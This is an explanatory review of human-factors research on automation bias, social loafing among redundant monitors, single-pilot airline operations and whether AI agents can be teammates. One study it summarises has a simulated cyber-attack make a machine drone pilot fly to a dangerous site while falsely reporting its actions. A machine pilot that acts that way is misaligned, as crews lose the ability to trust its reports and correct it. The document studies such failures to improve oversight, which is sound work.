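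| Situation | Each person misses | Failures nobody deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Two people watch independently | 30% | 9% |
| Each leans on the other | 50% | 25% |
| Their shared display hides 20% of failures | 30% | 21% |
| Only the first can act, and the second speaks up half the time | 30% | 20% |

Two people who rely on each other catch hardly more machine errors than one person alone. If the shared display were the only reason each person misses 30 percent of the errors, the second person would catch nothing that the first missed.

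In general, if one person alone misses a fraction *m* of failures, two people whose errors are independent do better as long as each misses less than √*m*, which is about 55 percent here. If someone misses only 1 percent alone, each member of a pair could miss almost 10 percent and the pair would still do better. Shared causes of error matter more for such careful people. If a tenth of their misses come from a display they both use, the pair misses about 0.11 percent of failures, 11 times as many as if their errors were independent.

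Adding still more people can make a team miss more failures. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each new person makes everyone about 15 percent less reliable. If that means 15 percentage points, and one operator alone misses 30 percent of failures, two operators together miss 20 percent, three miss 22 percent and four miss 32 percent.

### Crews compared with individuals

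Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt tested the assumption in a study published in 2000. The 144 students flew the researchers' usual simulated flight task in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In the two-person crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

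Adding a second person made no significant difference to errors of omission or commission. According to Skitka's report to NASA, the average across one- and two-person crews was 1.85 of the six unannounced events missed and 3.25 of the six wrong instructions followed. If students working alone missed about 1.85 events, a second person watching independently should have reduced that to about 0.6. A difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews in each group.

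The experiment does not show which condition failed. The co-pilots may have watched less because they had a partner, or because they were doing multiplication. They may also have noticed events but not spoken up in the ten seconds before a gauge returned to normal.

Professional crews make these errors too. Skitka's report mentions a companion simulation with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, apparently the study that Mosier and colleagues published in 2001. Cymek and colleagues cite the 2001 study as finding no obvious benefit from teamwork. However, no pilots flew alone in the Ames simulation, so any comparison with individuals needs data from elsewhere. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that automation bias persists in crews than that a crew does no better than one pilot.

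### Social loafing

One reason a pair may perform worse than expected is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a group than alone. Skitka's report describes an older experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams explained loafing by proposing that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they think their own effort will help produce a result they value. Loafing is therefore stronger when nobody can tell who did what, when the task seems unimportant, when a co-worker is doing well, or when one person's work duplicates another's. All four conditions can easily hold when two people watch a reliable machine.

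Researchers have to record how often each person checks a machine to find out whether people loaf when they monitor it. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues did this with people who believed they were working either alone or with a crewmate. Those who believed they had a crewmate checked the automation significantly less, and Cymek and colleagues report that this raised their risk of omission errors. But the study did not compare the combined work of two people with that of one. People working alone already checked almost everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

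Cymek and colleagues made that comparison with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. Everyone had two manual tasks and supervised an automatic system that made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. Half believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only their joint result would count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses. People with a partner checked 85 each, and each pair together covered 125. If both partners had checked as often as someone working alone, and independently, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore eliminated roughly half of the expected gain over working alone.

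Cymek and colleagues' experiment was too small to support their conclusion that the second person did not make the system more reliable. Pairs checked 125 diagnoses and left 19 unchecked, while individuals checked 112 and left 32 unchecked. They drew their conclusion because this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but it would matter if it were real. The trend over time is more worrying. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' advantage was gone after the first two of the 12 periods.

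The automation in this experiment never failed, so nobody missed anything by checking less. Checking less can even be sensible, because one person's check adds less if a partner is probably making the same one. But it becomes dangerous if each person overestimates how much the other is checking.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that loafing leads to missed failures. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than individuals. A drop of that size can cancel the whole benefit of adding a second person. If a person working alone finds 89 percent of failures, each loafing partner finds 67 percent. If the partners' misses are independent, the pair together finds 1 − 0.33², or 89 percent.

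### When people work harder instead

People sometimes work harder instead of loafing, to make up for a partner they expect to do badly. Psychologists call this social compensation. When a co-worker performs poorly, the result depends more on one's own work, which removes one of the conditions for loafing.

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, looked for loafing among people who evaluated inspection data, which inspectors use to find hidden defects in parts such as those of nuclear plants. In one experiment, people who believed that someone else would repeat their inspection worked as hard as people who thought they were the only inspector. In another, people who checked the work of a supposedly more experienced inspector did better, although Bertović had expected them to make less effort.

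Bertović offers compensation and limitations of the method as possible explanations. Compensation is a slightly odd fit, since a checker should have less reason to make up for poor work when the predecessor is more experienced. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone with a partner will loaf.

Seeing a partner's work may matter more than hearing about it. In a study by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products that someone else had already checked. When they saw that the first person made almost no errors, they checked less and less, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

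### Inspecting parts after a robot

A machine can also replace the first inspector. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and students moved a small window over them to see each part clearly. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects, though the experimenters had prepared the marks. The marks covered every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five.

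Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a test for a difference in only one direction, and a test for either direction would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The two groups uncovered about the same area of each board and spent about the same time on it. So the students who followed the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them, just as some students in the life-support simulation opened readings without taking them in. A supervisor who tracked only how long they worked would not have detected the problem.

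This may not have been social loafing. The students had seen the robot mark 72 defects without a miss, so they had good reason to expect few unmarked ones. They might have searched just as inattentively if ordinary software had made the marks. An experiment could settle this by giving a third group the same marks, described as the output of a tool, with no mention of a team. Other results on loafing with machines are mixed. An earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alongside a robot found no loss of performance, and *Idle Minds* reports that the effect of AI on loafing varied.

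The second inspection was still valuable. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and students working alone missed about 19. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the robot and student together missed 1.7. They would have missed about 0.8 if the student had been as attentive as someone working alone, so inattention doubled the number of missed defects.

### Crew training and assigned checks

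Defenders of two-person crews can reply that most of these experiments used students who had never learned to work as a crew. Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which teaches them to make good use of everyone's knowledge and ask for one another's opinions. NASA researchers trace this training to a series of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault.

The training aims to make people more willing to speak up, which the loafing experiments mostly did not test because they kept partners from talking. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes a finding that captains of crews with fewer errors voiced more plans and asked for more information. This is consistent with the case for training but does not prove it, because better captains may both talk more and make fewer mistakes.

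The evidence is stronger for making each person's contribution visible. In a second version of Cymek's 2018 experiments, people with partners expected feedback on their own performance. They then monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. An assigned cross-check can work the same way if it gives one named person a particular item to verify and records whether they did.

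Telling people to check did little to help Skitka's students, and professional crews can skip assigned checks, as the Air Inter crew did near Strasbourg. Even careful checking won't catch the error if both people compare their work with the same wrong number, so a cross-check should use a different source where one exists.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. The experiments on loafing are limited evidence that little would be lost, because they mainly tested whether a second person catches the machine's errors. A second pilot also catches the first pilot's errors and notices if the first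 pilot can no longer fly.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety could not be demonstrated. They drew on literature reviews, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, with the solo period set at 150 minutes.

| What the second pilot provides | Proposed substitute | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
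| Notices illness or drowsiness | Sensors or visits by cabin crew | Sensors miss some kinds of incapacity, and visits leave gaps |
| Cross-checks decisions | Software or self-checks | Software can't cover every decision, and people miss their own errors |
| Can take over at once | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
| Covers toilet breaks | Waiting | The urge may be too strong to wait |

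In an older simulation in which a pilot became subtly incapacitated, a colleague took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice, about 90 seconds on average. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, they would arrive an average of seven and a half minutes after the problem began, and might still miss subtle signs. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. Drowsiness is a more common problem. In one of the simulator experiments, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

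The clearest example of cross-checking came from a simulated medical emergency in the cabin. The pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for the diversion, and the pilots found the error only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together using a standard list of steps. This is a single case, but the second pilot helped correct a human error that an alarm on the aircraft's systems might not have caught.

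Some results were more favourable to flying alone. Pilots rated the solo workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be a harder test. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

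Failing to demonstrate equal safety does not show that solo flying is unsafe. The researchers could not assess how well several planned systems would work because the manufacturers did not give them the details. Current rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, which leaves the other effectively alone, though for less time than solo flying would.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, takes a firmer view, arguing that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, so it has an interest in the outcome, as do the manufacturers who sell the aircraft. But *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a medical journal article, also describes the sensors for detecting pilot incapacity as unavailable or not reliable enough.

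EASA accepted that equivalence could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits, and shifted its rulemaking to new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. Airlines could then compare how soon a sensor and a colleague detect the same pilot's drowsiness. They would learn much less about how a long period alone affects a pilot's performance. The project's literature review found no good evidence on that effect.

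## Whether a machine can be a teammate

Software that cross-checks a lone pilot's decisions would do part of a second pilot's job. Some researchers think that a machine with such a role can be a member of the team. Their argument runs:

1. Team members depend on one another, share goals, keep track of what the others know and intend, and adjust to them.
2. Some machines now do these things.
3. So engineers should design these machines as teammates, and researchers should study them as teammates.

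In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare two machines that a military pilot might depend on. An autopilot makes difficult decisions about stability, but the pilot treats it as part of the controls. The same pilot would probably hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to trust the drone to help when the situation changes. Lyons and colleagues think depending on a machine this closely can lead people to treat it as a teammate.

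People treat machines as teammates so readily that their doing so is weak evidence for step 2. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other. These participants felt they were in a team with the computer and thought its information was friendlier and better, even though a desktop computer in 1996 did not keep track of what they knew or intended.

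Machines that coordinate well with one another may coordinate badly with people. OpenAI Five, a group of five AI players, beat a team of human champions at the video game Dota 2. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) reports that the AI players did worse with human partners because they had learned to play only with other machines.

Step 3 follows only if people also work better with a machine designed as a teammate than with one designed as a tool. That claim needs its own evidence, because a machine could meet every condition in step 1 and still be more useful as a tool.

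### Ten requirements for a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what a machine would have to do to be a good team member. It starts from the "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may break the ordinary rules of the road, but can turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car has become less predictable.

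They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into such an agreement. The table applies their ten requirements to current AI agents based on language models.

| A team player must | Do current agents? |
|---|---|
| Commit to the joint goal and signal when it can't do its part | Partly. They work towards a stated goal but tend to presume common ground |
| Model what others intend and are doing | Partly. They infer intentions from text but often keep no lasting model of the person |
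| Be predictable, and predict others | Partly. A change of instructions can alter their behaviour in ways users don't see |
| Accept direction | Largely. Users can set limits, interrupt and redirect them |
| Make its status and intentions obvious | Partly. They can show plans and actions but state their assumptions inconsistently |
| Interpret others' signals | Partly. They resolve unclear wording but can miss deeper disagreement about the task |
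| Negotiate goals | Partly. They can revise a goal on request but may not ask when it is unclear |
| Plan jointly and keep revising the plan | Largely. Users can plan with them before and during the work |
| Direct others' attention to what matters | Poorly. Users of one coding agent approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so most of these interruptions change nothing |
| Keep down the cost of coordinating | Unclear. Background files written for agents can add cost without improving results |

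These grades are judgements based on studies of separate behaviours, and products differ. Some of the requirements also conflict. For example, an agent that adapts to its user's habits may fit the work better but become harder to predict.

A good tool should also be predictable, accept direction and show what it is doing. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduce the test to whether users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and whether they can redirect it. A well-designed autopilot could pass this shorter test. Commitment, reading others' signals, negotiating goals and managing attention better distinguish a teammate from a tool, and current agents meet these requirements only partly or poorly. Step 2 of the argument is therefore only partly true.

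Managing attention is hard even for people with good equipment. Klein, Woods and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander could not tell whether one staff officer had noticed it, so he phoned to ask. An agent that writes an update into a shared file faces the same problem. It would have to find out who has read the update without pestering everyone.

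### Who is responsible

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that computers bear no legal or moral responsibility. A human teammate may have to answer for a careless mistake, but the people who built, bought or operated a machine are responsible for its errors, and calling the machine a teammate can hide this. Shneiderman notes that the US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" to make clear that the pilots are responsible for what the drones do.

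The word "teammate" may also mislead people about what the machine can do. Shneiderman quotes Nass and Victoria Groom, who wrote in 2007 that robots "fail as teammates". They argued that the label encourages people to expect a robot to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't. People who have not yet discovered the robot's limits may instead trust it too much. Nass's 1996 experiment gives this worry some support, since people who felt part of a team with the computer tended to think more highly of its information.

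Shneiderman would rather designers build "tele-bots", machines that do much of the work automatically but remain under human control, such as surgical robots and Mars rovers. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* connects this idea with Sheridan's work, and the idea does resemble supervisory control. Imitating people can also waste a machine's strengths. One team designed a rescue robot that sent text descriptions of its camera's view, when a photograph would have given the operators more information sooner.

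*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defends calling AI systems teammates. It counts an AI system as a team member if the system has a role and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. The report compares AI to a working animal, which can be a good partner without being human or an equal. It advises against giving AI human-like features. It also argues that calling AI a team member does not settle who is in control, because human teams also include people who give orders and people who follow them.

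If "teammate" only describes how the work is done, the animal comparison resolves the objection about responsibility. A search dog can't be held responsible for missing a survivor, but its handler still depends on it and adjusts to it. However, this definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the word. If a teammate need not be accountable, human-like or equal, the committee and Shneiderman could agree on a particular machine's design and disagree only about what to call it. The remaining question is whether the name changes how people behave. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same machine, calling it a teammate in one group and a tool in the other, and recording how often each group checks it.

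Another objection is that research on one person and one machine, or on a small crew, leaves out the organisation around them. A hospital's scheduling agent, for example, might work well with the nurses on one ward but fill beds that the emergency department needs. The nurses could rate it an excellent teammate while the hospital as a whole does worse. The agent's developer, who belongs to neither team, can also change its behaviour overnight with an update.

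The committee replies that thinking in terms of teams already means looking beyond one person and one machine. But it concedes that most team research concerns groups that work together for hours, usually in one place and with a fixed structure. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 papers from 2004 to 2021, shows that the evidence was narrow. Over half of the 68 empirical studies it covered had military or defence settings, and only three were case studies.

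### Drone crews with a machine pilot

The best-known experiments on machine teammates use a simulated drone with a crew of three on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer takes pictures of targets. They type messages to each other. For each target, the navigator should tell the pilot about the next waypoint, the pilot and photographer should agree on height and speed, and the photographer should then report whether the picture was good.

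*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three of these studies. In one, all 20 crews were made up entirely of people, but the navigator and photographer in half of them were told that the pilot was a machine. Those crews planned less and were less efficient at the targets, although they liked the pilot more and reported less workload. Believing that a teammate is a machine may therefore be enough to change how people work together. However, only the other crews had met their pilot before the task, which might explain some of the difference.

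*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) then tested a real machine pilot, a computer model of human thinking with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, built before today's language models. It handled free text poorly, and a misspelling such as "haere" for "H-area" could confuse it, so its teammates had a guide to writing clear messages.

Ten crews had the machine, ten had a novice human pilot, and ten had an experimenter who acted as an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions. The first three scores in the table start at 1,000 and lose points for errors or delays.

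| Average | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the machine and crews with a novice did not differ significantly in mission score, but with ten crews of each kind, this is weak evidence that they were equally good. The machine also stopped responding in four of its 50 missions, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. If the estimates were close to the average, counting the four missions as zero would lower the machine crews' score from 293 to about 270. That would not change the comparison with novices, but few crews would accept a pilot who stops responding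 in one mission out of 12.

The machine had scored 889 as a pilot in 120 test runs with simple software partners, better than the novices did with people, but it scored 608 with human partners. As with OpenAI Five, its results with other software poorly predicted its results with people.

Cooke and colleagues attribute the crews' difficulties to how information moved between members. Members can "push" information by offering it before anyone asks, or "pull" it by asking. The machine identified the information it needed but did not anticipate what the others needed, so they had to ask. Over time the people became more like the machine and anticipated one another's needs less. On this account, replacing one member changed how the other two worked, even though their own jobs stayed the same.

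Machine crews asked about one another's status less than the other crews did. Between the first and last missions, such inquiries fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in novice crews but stayed between 5 and 6 in machine crews. Although the report describes machine crews as pulling information more than they pushed it, the main difference seems to be that they communicated less in both directions.

Expert crews improved with practice, while the scores of machine crews fell between the first mission and the last. Expert crews' odds of dealing successfully with unexpected events, such as a new target, were about four times those of novice crews and seven times those of machine crews. The expert's questions may have taught the others what to share and when, which is why the National Academies' committee suggests that AI could coach a team's coordination. But the expert also flew better than the novices, so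 the questions may not explain the whole advantage.

The researchers also measured how regularly the pattern of messages repeated. The pattern was rigid in machine crews, erratic in novice crews and in between in expert crews. They suggest that moderate flexibility helps a crew adapt. But the expert's script could have produced both the pattern and the good results, so the comparison doesn't show that one caused the other.

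### When the machine pilot fails

In the third study, 20 crews flew ten missions over two sessions, with an experimenter playing the machine pilot and imitating its limited vocabulary. Sometimes a display lost information, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what came next. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a dangerous site and give a false report of what it was doing.

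Crews improved overall, sending more information without being asked and requesting less. As the missions went on, they overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's own failures, and they handled the cyber-attack badly. Perhaps serious faults are hard to notice in a pilot that often fails to understand messages. The study had no crews with an ordinary human pilot, so we can't tell whether people would have noticed a human pilot's failures sooner.

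The researchers compared one strong crew with one weak crew in the final mission. Everyone in the strong crew sent more messages during each failure, and the crew overcame every failure, including the attack. In the weak crew, the navigator sent nothing while the automated pilot was malfunctioning. Two crews are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that people need to keep talking to one another when the machine between them stops passing on information.

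Bhatti, Demir and colleagues looked at this more closely in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, a study of 30 crews in which a person again played the machine, this time as the pilot. Each crew flew one normal mission and then four with failures. The other two crew members pushed more information to each other during the failures. The paper's abstract reports that they pushed less to the pilot, but its results report an increase from the navigator. The normal mission always came first, so practice could explain some of the change. The pilot's script did not allow it to push any information, so the study shows how people treat a machine that doesn't volunteer information, not one that anticipates their needs.

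### An AI newcomer called Vero

The drone crews had a machine from the start. Larson's (2021) Northwestern University dissertation, *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, studied what happens when a machine joins people who have already worked together. In the experiment, 149 people in 63 teams did one round of problem-solving and creative tasks without a machine, then two more with "Vero", supposedly an AI but actually played by a person using a script and animations.

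Vero helped some teams with the task itself, some with working together, and the rest with both. Teams responded less positively when Vero helped only with teamwork. They accepted this help from a Vero that also worked on the task, so their objection was to a newcomer that did none of the work. An AI that only coordinates people, one of the roles the National Academies' committee proposed exploring, might therefore meet resistance. The expert drone pilot, by contrast, improved coordination while doing an essential job.

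People's expectations of an AI teammate also affected how they fitted Vero into their sense of who knew what, which was related to how the team communicated. Managers could prepare a team by explaining what a new system is good at. But every team received Vero, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an AI newcomer from the effect of a human newcomer or of practice. A person played Vero, so the results show how people receive a machine in a given role, but not how well a real machine would perform it.

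### Language-model agents in teams

Language models have largely removed the need for carefully worded messages, but understanding a sentence is only part of keeping common ground. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reviews several measured results on the other parts. In a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, language models writing turns in a conversation checked or acknowledged understanding less than people did. Those models are now old, but more recent work still finds that models can fail to ask clarifying questions and that people give AI models infrequent and poor feedback. Misunderstandings can therefore last because neither side checks for them.

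Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2026 that giving AI agents files describing a project's context raised the cost of running them and did not generally improve their success. AI may be more useful for helping people understand each other. Li and colleagues tested a system that maps each team member's ideas and combines the maps, and ten design teams reported a stronger shared understanding when using it. But these were the teams' own ratings, and people can feel that they agree when they don't.

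Lindley and colleagues' main contribution is a theory, which they have not yet tested, that a team on a longer project builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts away from it as the work changes, and then has to rebuild it. Suppose a group of scientists records a rule for excluding poor samples in a file, and an agent uses it to analyse the data. On a later call, the scientists agree to relax the rule, but nobody updates the file. The agent still follows the file correctly, and a statistician who joins the next day reads the same file and finds nothing wrong with the result.

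A person listening to the call would have known about the change. Thoms described a similar loss on the frigates, where the electronic picture kept the contacts but not the discussion of what they meant. Lindley and colleagues recommend that a system make clear whether a stored plan or decision still applies, and prompt people to reconsider it at important moments.

They drew on three cases: a small scientific team, a machine-learning research team and their own work with agents. In the scientific team, writing specifications for the agents also helped the members understand one another, because they had to settle things they might otherwise have left vague. In the drone crews, by contrast, people with a machine pilot exchanged less information. The difference may be whether the machine gives people a reason to talk. But the evidence from the scientific team comes mainly from interviews and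 observation of four people, with no similar team working without agents for comparison.

To test the theory, researchers would need to measure understanding repeatedly over a project. Every week, they could ask each person separately which goals and decisions were still current, then compare the answers with one another and with the files the agents were using. Half the teams could have agents that ask for confirmation whenever a file has gone unchanged for some time. If the theory is right, those teams should make fewer errors from outdated decisions, and this benefit should outweigh the time spent answering the agents' questions.
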